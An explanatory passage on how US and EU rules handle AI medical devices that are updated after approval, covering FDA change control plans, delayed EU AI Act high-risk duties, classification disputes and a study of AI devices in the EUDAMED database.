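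In the United States, a manufacturer can seek advance authorisation for future changes by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will test and introduce them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA published draft guidance on such plans in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024).

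A plan might, for example, allow quarterly recalibration of a sepsis model as long as sensitivity stays above 60% on new patients. It wouldn't cover a change it doesn't describe, such as a new label. If the plan's tests measure performance against a poor label, or against outcomes the model has already altered, a harmful update could still pass. It is also unclear how much manufacturers need such plans. The FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by 2022, but *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) notes that little was known about how often manufacturers updated them.

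**In the European Union**, medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor products after sale. The AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), these include continuous risk management, checks on training and test data, logs of how the system operates, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. Article 72 also requires monitoring after a system goes on the market. These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

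Manufacturers are still unsure which products the duties will cover. In September 2026, the European Commission consulted on guidelines for classifying high-risk systems. The trade association MedTech Europe objected that the guidelines could create legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The same digest reports that the British government has accepted recommendations for a new framework for AI in healthcare, with staged authorisation and closer monitoring after release.

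European regulators and hospitals can also have trouble finding out which devices use AI. Newsbeast describes a 2026 study of 1,546 software entries in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. The researchers found documented AI functions in 386 of the products, but they could identify only 28 of these from the database itself and had to search other public sources for the rest.
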